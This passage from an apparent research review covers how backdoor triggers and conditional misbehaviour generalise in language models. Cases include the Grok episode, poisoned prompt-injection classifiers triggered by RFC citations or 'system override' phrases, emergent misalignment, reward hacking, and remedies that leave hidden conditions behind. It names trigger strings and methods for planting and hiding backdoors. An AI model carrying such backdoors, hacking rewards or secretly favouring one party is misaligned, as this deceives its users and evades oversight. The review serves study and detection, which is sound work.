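Two details support him. When he asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok searched broadly and wrote a long comparison of both sides. When another user tested the original wording, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead of Musk's and answered "Palestine". Grok seems to have been searching for something like "the view that counts as mine", which it sometimes treated as Musk's view and sometimes as its own.

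On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation. It said that Grok, when asked for its opinion, reasoned that an AI has none, but that as a product of xAI it should find out what the company or Musk had said. The company added an instruction to the prompt not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Willison (2025) also reported a second change, an instruction to rely on the model's own knowledge when asked about its identity.

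If this account is right, nobody had to train the model to be loyal to Musk. It had a general habit of looking to its owner for guidance, and facts from pretraining identified Musk as the owner. This is an example of the office rule, with "my owner" as the office. The experiment with the presidents had the same structure, except that the name came from a code rather than a chain of inference.

The evidence is only suggestive. The prompt didn't mention Musk's name, which rules out an explicit instruction there but not an influence from the training data, and xAI published no experiments to support its explanation. A lot of text online links Grok with Musk, so a loose association between the two could have produced the same searches without any notion of ownership. Looking up Musk's opinions is also very different from advancing his interests.

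To help decide between these explanations, a researcher could tell the original model, under its original prompt, that xAI has a new owner, and ask the same questions. If the model searched for the new owner's views, the habit was tied to the role. If it still searched for Musk's, the habit could be tied to him or to the association between his name and Grok's. Giving a different model the same prompt, but with another company's name and owner, would show whether the habit depends on Musk.

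## Triggers that also fire on similar inputs

Experiments with artificial conditions avoid the ambiguity of the Grok case because the researchers choose the phrase, topic or combination that should trigger the behaviour, and can change one part of it at a time.

Such experiments can test whether the behaviour is exact, meaning that it appears for the intended inputs and stays off for similar ones. They can separately test whether the underlying representation is exact. A model may answer normally when an input only resembles the trigger, while its internal vectors still differ from those of a model without the backdoor.

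### A citation as the trigger

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained the 1.5B Qwen-2.5 model to label messages as harmless or as *prompt injections*, which are attempts to override a model's instructions. The training changed only an *adapter*, a small set of additional weights. A few training examples were injections mislabelled as harmless, and each began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which looks like a citation of an internet standard. After training, the model labelled every test injection that began with this phrase as harmless. On messages without it, the model was as accurate as a normal classifier.

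Lelle expected the model to learn the structure of the phrase, a technical authority followed by a numbered section, because a small adapter could store that more compactly than an exact string. To test this, Lelle put 42 prefixes in front of the test injections, in ten categories that vary the parts of the phrase separately. For example, "per ISO 27001 section 4.2.1" keeps the structure but changes the authority. The table shows how often the prefixes in each category worked, for Qwen and for a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model trained on the same data.

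| Prefix | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|
| The trained phrase | 100% | 97% |
| The same phrase with other capitals, spacing or punctuation | 98% | 74% |
| Another RFC citation with a section | 92% | 26% |
| RFC without a section | 81% | 27% |
| Section without an RFC | 3% | 27% |
| Another technical authority with a section | 20% | 48% |
| Another technical authority without a section | 16% | 59% |
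| Legal or regulatory citation | 3% | 48% |
| Random rare phrase | 3% | 22% |
| Claim of authority | 1% | 8% |

In Qwen, the structure made almost no difference. Other authorities triggered the behaviour about equally rarely with and without a section number, while an RFC usually triggered it even without one. The model had learned to respond to "RFC" followed by a number, which Lelle calls token-level generalisation. Lowercase "rfc" also worked, so the condition was slightly broader than one exact token.

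Nothing in the training data discouraged this. The correctly labelled examples had no prefixes, so none paired a different citation with the right answer. The data therefore fitted "respond to any RFC" as well as "respond to this exact phrase".

The behaviour also became broader as it became more reliable. A Qwen model that responded to the exact phrase only 53% of the time responded to other RFC citations with a section 26% of the time. The model in the table responded to them almost as often as to the exact phrase. Training on more examples of a trigger therefore doesn't necessarily make its condition narrower.

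### The same phrase in another model

Given the same data, Llama instead learned to respond to the start of the prefix. Prefixes beginning with "per" worked 90% of the time, and all others 10%, which is why RFC citations worked *less* often than citations of other authorities. The nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" also worked 90% of the time, because Llama splits "perfunctory" into several tokens, the first of which is "per". The one prefix that began with "PER" in capitals worked only 8% of the time. A second Llama model gave similar results, and a third never learned the trigger reliably.

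Lelle has no explanation for why the two models learned to respond to different words. "RFC" is rare and carries most of the meaning, but "per", a common word, comes first. Qwen may also respond slightly to "per". Lelle attributes Qwen's weak response to other authorities to its having learned a little of the citation structure, but the three prefixes of this type that Lelle names as most effective all contain "per".

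Lelle found a third pattern with a longer phrase, after training more Qwen models to respond to "system override authorized by admin token A7X". They responded to it roughly 70–90% of the time, and hardly ever to unrelated prefixes. In one of these models, changing the verb or the final code barely affected the response rate, while putting the whole phrase in capitals halved it. Lelle concludes that the models had learned a combination of several words. That is plausible, but every variant kept "system override" and "admin token" in some form, so one of those phrases could have been mostly responsible for triggering the response.

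Principals' names rarely appear alone. If every training conversation refers to A as "Senator" followed by his surname, one model might attach the behaviour to the surname and another to "Senator". The second model would then show the behaviour for any senator.

### Three words in any order

In "the user will harm B to help A", the order of the names determines who benefits. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, tested whether word order matters for a trigger. They used an 8-billion-parameter version of Gaperon, a French and English model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor for research. When a certain three-word Latin phrase follows English text, the model continues in French. The backdoor was planted during the model's original training, so the result may not carry over fully to fine-tuning.

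The three-word phrase worked 98.9% of the time in its normal order. Four of the five other word orders worked at least 96% of the time, while complete reversal lowered the rate to 70%. Shuffling the nine tokens that make up the words nearly always broke the trigger. The trigger therefore depends on each word being intact, but mostly not on the order of the words.

Kulumba and colleagues traced this to the early layers, where attention heads seem to assemble each word and add the results at the last position in the text. This loses the word order, as plain addition of word vectors does. The loss is harmless for a fixed phrase, since the three words hardly ever occur together by chance. But a loyalty whose condition ignores word order would also fire on plans against its own principal.

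### Triggers that use existing circuits

Prakash and colleagues found that fine-tuning on arithmetic strengthened circuits that a Llama model already had. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) asked whether Gaperon's backdoor also uses existing circuits. They studied versions of Gaperon with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters.

They used activation patching to find the ten attention heads that contributed most when the real trigger replaced a fake Latin phrase. They then found the ten that contributed most when ordinary French or German text replaced English text. To compare the lists, they calculated the Jaccard index:

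J = heads on both lists / heads on at least one list

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so three to six of the ten heads were on both lists. Chance alone would give less than 0.01. Disabling the shared heads made German text much harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger. Disabling them had no significant effect on French in the two larger models, perhaps because their training included so much French. The evidence that the trigger depends on these heads is therefore stronger for German.

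The reuse seems to involve producing the behaviour more than detecting its condition. The models recognise the trigger within the first quarter of their layers, but the clearest shared heads for French in the 8B model are close to the output. These heads help produce French whether or not a trigger caused it.

Between recognition and output, the signal seems to travel separately from the model's representation of French. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to distinguish French from English text, and these classified triggered text as English through most of the later layers. Yet disrupting the vector at the last position in any layer stopped the switch to French, so the signal was present throughout. Only the final layer turned it into French words. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal runs perpendicular to the model's direction for French, but that direction is poorly defined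 in these layers, so the evidence better supports the narrower finding that the probes miss the signal.

A probe for "A gains" might likewise read the text correctly and still miss the signal that sets off a loyalty.

### Topics

A topic has vaguer boundaries than a phrase. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient. They then asked questions unrelated to recipes, each in an ordinary version and a sea-themed version.

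When poisonous recipes made up 20% of the training data, the model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% of the time to a question about making quick money in the maritime industry, and 1.4% of the time to one about a seafood dinner party. The same questions without the sea theme produced no misaligned answers. A tester who asked any one of the sea-themed questions five times would more likely than not have received only normal answers.

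The condition had spread from fish dishes to the sea in general. The normal recipes were negative examples only for food without fish. No training example showed normal behaviour when the topic was a fishing trip, so training did not exclude fishing trips from the condition.

A condition tied to one person can be much more selective. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) found that two speech-recognition models misbehaved on 90.2% and 97.0% of one speaker's recordings, but on only 1.7% and 0% of other people's.

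### Traces of near misses

When a model behaves normally on a near miss, its output doesn't show whether the resemblance affected its internal computation. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare the internal vectors of a suspect model and a clean one. They first fine-tune the clean model until its vectors match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to involve the suspect's backdoor, so the clean model learns the suspect's ordinary habits but not the backdoor. If the two models' vectors still differ strongly on a new prompt, the suspect is probably computing something unusual.

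For each prompt, they calculate 1 minus the cosine between the two models' vectors at the last token and add this up over all layers. They then compare a group of prompts with ordinary ones:

z = (group's average score − average score of ordinary prompts) / standard deviation of ordinary prompts' scores

A group with z = 0 is typical. If the scores follow a bell curve, anything above 1.645 would be in the top 5%.

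Haselhorst and colleagues trained four backdoors into copies of the 7B Qwen model. About half of the backdoor-related examples met the condition, and the other half were near misses with normal answers. One model replies with a Voldemort quotation if the user is obsessed with Harry Potter. Neither an interest in the books nor an obsession with something else is enough. This backdoor fired on every test prompt that met the condition and on almost no others.

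Its vectors also responded to prompts that only partly matched the trigger. Prompts about Harry Potter without the obsession had z = 6.09, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional world had z = 5.01. In other results in the paper, the Harry Potter score is almost the same, but the obsession score is only about 3. Both kinds of prompt scored well outside the ordinary range.

The trace grew stronger as the behaviour became more exact. After a few dozen training steps, the model still misfired on many prompts that didn't meet the condition, and the prompts about Harry Potter already stood out. Their z-score kept rising until the behaviour was stable. Training had stopped the misfires, but the near misses still differed internally from ordinary prompts.

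The table adds the other three models and one that different researchers trained to respond to a literal string. The near misses here are separate test prompts.

| Condition | z, condition met | z, near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Federal employee asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| User in severe emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Openly racist prompt | 10.4 | 0.5 |
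| The word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars | 14.9 | 6.1 |

Near misses left no clear trace in the models for distress and racism, so a trigger that is exact in behaviour isn't always represented inexactly inside the model. But related wording did leave traces even in the model for the literal string. Prompts such as "you are now deployed" were among the highest-scoring for that model, although none of them set off the behaviour.

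A simpler explanation is that the suspect model had trained on many prompts about Harry Potter and the clean model hadn't, which could make their vectors differ on the topic with or without a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues raise this problem for another of their models, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The low scores for distress and racism are some evidence against this explanation, because those models had also trained on near misses. A control model trained on the same prompts, but always with normal answers, would show how much of the trace comes from the topic alone.

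### Conditions with two parts

The model in the second row of the table gives answers that favour redistribution only if the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a view on policy. Prompts about education policy had z = 3.14, and prompts in which the user claimed to be a civil rights lawyer had z = 3.01, so an auditor who knew nothing about the backdoor could have found each part separately near the top of the ranking. The behaviour may be less exact than in the Harry Potter model, since Haselhorst and colleagues say only that no single part "robustly fires" it.

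The scores also suggest that the full condition has little more effect than its two parts added together. If the parts left independent traces, a prompt with both should have a z of about 3.1 + 3.0 = 6.1, and the actual figure was 7.0. The scores would add in that case because, for small differences, 1 minus the cosine is roughly proportional to the squared length of the difference between the vectors, and squared lengths add up when the differences are perpendicular.

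In the Harry Potter model, the scores for the parts of the condition add up to 9–11, but prompts that met the full condition scored 204. The difference could come from a detector for the combination, or from the model preparing to quote Voldemort, which changes its answer far more than a political slant does. Both comparisons are rough because the scores for the parts and for the whole come from different sets of prompts.

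Neither pattern is evidence of binding, because a two-part condition requires only that both cues be present, as in the original toy model. A better test would be a user who mentions that her sister works for the Justice Department and then asks about housing policy. Both cues are present, but the user isn't the federal employee. A model that had bound the job to the user would answer normally, while one that only detected both cues would give the slanted answer.

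The z-score can't replace this test because it measures how far a model's vectors are from the reference but not in which direction. A model could represent "the user will harm B to help A" and "the user will harm A to help B" quite differently and still give them the same z-score. Different scores wouldn't prove binding either, since wording can also affect them.

### Traces and causes

Weights that reveal a backdoor's trigger don't necessarily help produce its behaviour. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) identified part of a trigger phrase from a model's weights alone. But when Khilar restored all the weights used to identify it to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

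Lelle found a milder mismatch in the Qwen classifier. The weight matrices called gate projections changed most in models with the backdoor. Replacing their outputs in four neighbouring layers with a clean model's lowered the trigger's success from 73% to 10% at best. Doing the same with the down projections, which had changed less, lowered it to 3%. These results differ by only two of the 30 test inputs. Stronger evidence is that replacing the down projections' outputs substantially disrupted the trigger at 13 of 25 positions in the network, compared with 6 for the gate projections.

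The same caution applies to loyalties. Lamerton and Roger's models trained with negative examples almost never favoured other politicians, but nobody has checked whether B1, the politician who most often triggered the model trained only on positive examples, still partly activates the loyalty inside them. If he does, a researcher could remove what A and B1 have in common from the model's vectors and see whether the loyalty to A also disappears. If it does, the loyalty depends on features that A shares with B1, and the negative examples have only taught the model not to act on them for B1. Later fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose might weaken that exception, and B1 would then benefit from a loyalty meant for A.

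## Behaviours trained under one system prompt

The activation condition can also be the job a developer gives the model, which companies usually describe in the system prompt, for instance "You are a tax adviser" or "You assist the staff of Senator A". If someone trains a behaviour only under the second prompt, will the model show it only when assisting Senator A's staff?

A much more innocent habit spread beyond the system prompt it was trained under. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a rise in mentions of goblins and gremlins in ChatGPT's answers. One of the rewards used to train ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which a system prompt produced, happened to favour metaphors about such creatures. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI gave the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but as mentions increased under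 that prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it.

This case is hard to interpret because OpenAI also trained later models on earlier models' answers, some of which contained goblins. Controlled experiments can rule out that explanation.

### The Persona Hierarchy Model

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, propose an explanation for when such habits spread. A chat model has a default persona, the helpful assistant that appears when there is no system prompt. Other prompts produce local personas, which on this account still depend partly on the default one. A behaviour therefore spreads when it is trained under a prompt close to the default, because the training changes the shared part, but stays local when the prompt is distant, because the training mostly changes the local part.

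To test this, they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly about maths, praising and confirming a user's answer, and writing code that passes only the visible tests. The last is a form of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well without doing the task. They used 15 system prompts and trained a separate model for each combination of base model, behaviour and prompt, making 120 fine-tuned models in total.

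They then tested each model under its training prompt and under others, leaving out prompts that asked for the behaviour outright, and calculated

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts

For example, a Qwen model that learned to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant" did so in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under other prompts, a narrowness of 16.6 percentage points. For a Qwen model that learned reward hacking under the same prompt, the rates were 69.0% and 69.5%, a narrowness of −0.5 points, so the prompt made almost no difference. A narrowness near 0 can also mean that the model never learned the behaviour, so the rate under the training prompt matters too.

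Before any fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues measured how far each system prompt moves the model from its default state. They ran the model on 10,000 web texts under each prompt and averaged its internal vectors at the last input token. The distance was 1 minus the cosine between that average and the average without a system prompt. They used the middle layers, where patching had the largest effect on learned behaviours.

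Narrowness increased with distance. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, so distance accounts for roughly half of the variation in narrowness for Qwen and a third for Llama. The rank correlations were lower, at 0.60 and 0.47, so a few extreme prompts may contribute a good deal to the correlations above.

It is less clear whether the distance measures a persona. Some of the 15 prompts describe characters, such as an angel, a merchant and a homunculus, but others include "Keep your reasoning short and concise" and a string of random words and symbols. Anything unusual about a prompt can move the vectors. The results support the claim that behaviours learned under unusual prompts spread less, whether or not the prompt describes a character.

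### Where the behaviour depends on the prompt

Zhao and colleagues also used activation patching to find which positions in the text the behaviour depends on, replacing vectors with those from the original model. They patched either the system prompt and the marker that opens the user's turn, or the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The assistant's marker comes after the user's question and is the same whatever the system prompt. For goblins and reward hacking, the narrower a model's behaviour was, the more it depended on the vectors at the system prompt. Broad behaviours depended more on the assistant's marker. In the model that learned reward hacking under "You are a helpful assistant", patching the assistant's marker at one middle layer cut the rate from 72% to 46%.

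Zhao and colleagues suggest that the assistant's marker may carry the influence of the default persona. But a transformer's later positions can take in information from the system prompt, so the prompt may also influence the vectors at the marker. And a behaviour that depends on the system prompt's vectors could depend on the prompt's persona, its tone or a single odd word.

### Earlier training widens later learning

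A correlation can't show that distance from the default *causes* narrowness, so Zhao and colleagues trained some models in two stages. A model learned a behaviour without a system prompt in stage 1, then learned a behaviour with one in stage 2. The table shows the results when both stages taught the same behaviour, averaged over three stage 2 prompts.

| Behaviour | Stage 1 only, other prompts | Stage 2 only, other prompts | Both stages, other prompts | Both stages, stage 2 prompt |
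|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins | 46.4% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 72.8% |
| Confirming wrong answers | 52.3% | 46.1% | 70.8% | 77.5% |
| Reward hacking | 64.5% | 27.0% | 71.0% | 76.8% |

Stage 1 had already spread the behaviour, so models trained in both stages show it widely. In stage 2, goblin training under another prompt raised the rate under other prompts by a further 21.6 points, although the same training without stage 1 left the rest of the model's behaviour almost unchanged. For reward hacking, the stage 2 increase was only 6.5 points.

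Even unrelated stage 1 training reduced the narrowness of the behaviour taught in stage 2. Narrowness fell from 20.7 to 7.4 when stage 1 taught the goblin behaviour and stage 2 taught the model to confirm users' answers.

In another experiment, stage 1 taught the model to answer web texts under one system prompt as it would without any, and taught no target behaviour. With a "playful mentor" prompt, this training lowered the narrowness of later reward hacking from 18.5 to −0.1. Making the mentor imitate an angel, an amnesiac or a competitor lowered it only to between 7.4 and 11.6.

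This is good evidence that earlier training can change how far a later behaviour spreads, but the mentor's distance from the default doesn't fully explain the effect. Imitating the amnesiac brought the mentor closer to the default than imitating the competitor did, yet the goblin behaviour then spread less. In a control that used two unrelated personas in stage 1, the mentor's distance barely changed, but the narrowness of confirming wrong answers still fell from 26.0 to 16.9.

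Nobody has tested whether the same holds for loyalties. If it does, a loyalty trained under one company's system prompt could appear only under that prompt in one model but under any prompt in another, because of earlier harmless fine-tuning.

### Emergent misalignment and its containment

The behaviours described so far are at worst a nuisance. A more dangerous kind of spread is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow harmful task produces broad misbehaviour. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the insecure-code experiment that Banerjee draws on. According to Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4o trained this way gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

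So even the broad version depends partly on context. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, asked whether a model needs to see normal behaviour to confine the misbehaviour to one context. Saxena trained three models only on harmful medical advice. Every request ended with an instruction to answer between start and end tags, and every answer did so.

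The models gave misaligned answers to general questions 12.2–22.8% of the time with this instruction and 0.0–1.0% of the time without it. Adding benign medical examples made little difference. Saxena calls this dependence on the instruction *semantic containment*. Rewordings still worked about half as often as the original, so Saxena argues that the models respond to the instruction's meaning.

That conclusion goes too far, because the rewordings that Saxena reports all mention the same tags. In a second experiment, the trigger was an instruction to begin with "it looks like a duck". Variants such as "it quacks like a duck" also worked, but they all contained the word "duck". Lelle's classifier similarly responded to "RFC" and did not depend on the meaning of the whole citation. The models may also be responding to their own output, since writing the opening tag recreates the start of every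 harmful answer in the training data.

Zhao and colleagues got a less clear-cut result when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on risky financial advice, always with a trigger as the system prompt, and then asked it general questions outside finance. They also trained versions with a *regulariser*, a term added to the training objective that penalised the model for departing from its original answers when there was no system prompt. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

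| Trigger | Ordinary training, trigger present | Ordinary training, other prompts | Regulariser, trigger present | Regulariser, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random code | 60.7% | 49.3% | 61.3% | 4.6% |
| A date in 2031 | 60.8% | 40.3% | 59.5% | 2.1% |
| Homunculus persona | 67.0% | 27.7% | 61.1% | 2.4% |
| Session number | 57.1% | 48.8% | 68.8% | 3.3% |

Ordinary fine-tuning tied the misbehaviour only weakly to its trigger, with a mean narrowness of 19.9. The persona confined it best, which fits the idea that prompts further from the default confine a behaviour more. Adding the regulariser raised narrowness to between 56.6 and 65.4, while the misbehaviour stayed about as frequent under the trigger.

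The conflict with Saxena is smaller than it looks. Saxena repeated the experiment with financial advice and found much weaker containment. Llama 3.1 8B gave misaligned answers 21.25% of the time with the trigger and 13.75% without it, compared with 13.0% and 0.2% for medical advice. Saxena attributes this to financial ideas such as risk and return appearing throughout general knowledge, which makes them harder to isolate. Whatever the reason, a trigger that confines the effects of one kind of harmful training may not confine those of another.

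The regulariser's success also depends on what it penalises. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, such as medicine, and measured the same behaviour in others. The rates followed a regular pattern:

Φ⁻¹(rate in another domain) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. α and β are constants for each pair of domains. For unsafe advice on medicine and on do-it-yourself repairs, one line accounted for 97% of the variation across models and training settings.

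General restraints on training, such as penalising large weights, mostly moved models along the line, reducing the spread by weakening the behaviour in its own domain. Training only the last few layers lowered β for unsafe advice but not for sycophancy. Zhao and colleagues' regulariser could separate the two rates because it protected the model's behaviour in one context. However, they studied systemprompts rather than domains, so the comparison is loose.

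In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, a similar penalty suppressed reward hacking almost completely, even under the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that with the penalty, the model seldom tried the exploit, so the reward had little to reinforce.

### Remedies that leave a condition behind

Confinement is a problem for developers trying to remove misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues, whose models misbehaved on questions about the sea, tested three common remedies for emergent misalignment. Each made models look normal on standard questions but left some context-dependent misbehaviour, which the researchers call *conditional misalignment*.

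One remedy is to mix harmful examples with benign ones. GPT-4o models trained on insecure code and ordinary conversations gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. A system prompt asking for answers formatted as a Python string raised the rate to 25.0%. Another remedy is to train the model on benign data afterwards. With 10,000 benign examples, the rate under the coding prompt fell to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without that prompt.

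The third remedy, *inoculation prompting*, adds a system prompt during training that calls for the bad behaviour or makes it seem reasonable. Researchers hope the model will connect the behaviour with the prompt and act normally without it. Dubiński and colleagues used the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" when training GPT-4.1 to answer as Adolf Hitler. In nine of ten training runs, this removed the persona when there was no system prompt. With the training prompt restored, the models gave their name as Hitler nearly every time.

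Some models also showed the persona under "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite of the training prompt. They had apparently linked the behaviour to the prompt's words or subject rather than its instruction. A model trained to favour A under "You work for A" might likewise favour A under "You don't work for A". But results varied widely between training runs, and models trained with a different inoculation prompt showed the persona only under prompts very close to it.

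In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) attribute conditional misalignment to a flaw in the training data. If every medical example contains bad advice and every benign example is about something else, a medical context reliably predicts misbehaviour. Adding more benign examples that aren't about medicine does not change this.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B on bad security, legal or medical advice and a fixed number of benign examples. In some versions, half of the benign examples were copies of the other half, with the same normal answer but an added sentence about the user's situation. The table shows how often each model misbehaved on a general question when a sentence from the harmful field came first.

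| Benign examples | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Copies with nothing added | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| Copies with an everyday situation | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Copies with a situation from the harmful data | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

The most effective version showed the context together with a normal answer. The models still gave bad advice on 93–99% of requests within the harmful field, so the training had changed the condition from the user's situation to the request itself. Everyday situations also helped a good deal, which suggests that the original condition was partly that the user described a situation at all.

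Contrasting examples can also have the opposite effect. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean, contrasting examples can make a model learn a hidden trigger that the poisoned examples alone would barely have taught. Such examples therefore help determine which feature becomes the condition, as negative examples about other politicians do for loyalty to A.

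*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler account of which prompts bring out the misbehaviour. Fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the average of the harmful training data, as measured in the original model's vectors. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Models that were only instructed to act evil showed no such consistent pattern.

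Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment isn't the adoption of a general evil persona. Their result is evidence against a persona that is equally active everywhere, but not against one that appears more readily in familiar contexts. Their distance measure failed to predict the effect of paraphrasing a question, so it's of little use for comparing two prompts that differ by a few words.

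Their account suggests another reading of the Persona Hierarchy Model. A training prompt close to the default may also be close to most of the other test prompts, so the behaviour might spread because the prompts are similar, without a shared persona. Comparing the distance between each training prompt and each test prompt would show whether closeness to the default explains anything beyond this similarity.

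### Whether a confined behaviour serves anyone

None of Zhao and colleagues' 15 training prompts names a principal. The prompts differ in length, tone, subject and strangeness, and a model could use any of these differences to confine a behaviour to one prompt. In the backdoor test, none of the other system prompts contained a session number, so a model that misbehaved for one number might have done the same for any other.

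Averaging can hide this even when a test includes the right comparison. Suppose a model shows a behaviour 60% of the time under "You work for A", 50% under "You work for B", and 2% under each of nine unrelated prompts. The average over the other ten prompts is 6.8%, so narrowness is 53.2, close to the scores with the regulariser, even though the model hardly distinguishes A from B.

A better comparison changes only whom the model serves. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) did this with eight models, without fine-tuning them. Each model advised a fictional company on whether to cut an investment. According to a document, the chief executive would receive a bonus if profits reached a target, which the forecast either just cleared or just missed. Two sentences in the system prompt determined whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. All three versions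 mentioned all three parties, and the user's message asked for a recommendation to the party the model reported to.

Models reporting to the chief executive recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the budget when the forecast missed the target than when it cleared the target. The increase was 3.5 points for models reporting to the board and 4.3 for those reporting to the auditor. The 3.8-point gap between chief executive and auditor is only weak evidence on its own (p = 0.065, one-sided). There was no such effect for an investment that couldn't affect the bonus.

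A follow-up with four of the models kept the chief executive as supervisor and changed who received the bonus. The increase was 12.2 points when the bonus went to the supervisor and 4.2 when it went to another executive. This is the stronger result, because the model's job was the same in both cases. It suggests that these models responded to whether the person they reported to was also the person who gained. However, three of the original eight models showed no significant effect, and all eight are now old.

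The same design could test a fine-tuned loyalty. Suppose a model learned to encourage harmful plans that benefit A, but only under the prompt "You work for A, and B is a rival". The tester could swap the two names in the prompt and, separately, switch which of them benefits from the user's plan. The table shows how the model would behave under each of four rules it might have learned.

| System prompt | Who gains | A's name in the prompt | This exact prompt | The employer gains | A is the employer and gains |
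|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You work for A, and B is a rival | A | fires | fires | fires | fires |
| You work for A, and B is a rival | B | fires | fires | stays off | stays off |
| You work for B, and A is a rival | B | fires | stays off | fires | stays off |
| You work for B, and A is a rival | A | fires | stays off | stays off | stays off |

A model that serves A no matter who employs it would show the conditional behaviour whenever A gains, even under B's system prompt. If a model instead shows the behaviour whenever its employer gains, the behaviour is tied to the role of employer, and whoever writes the system prompt chooses the principal. This second model resembles the models that learned separate policies for named personas, except that the name can change.

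All four rules in the table could produce a high narrowness score if the comparison prompts mentioned neither politician and the test plans always benefited A.
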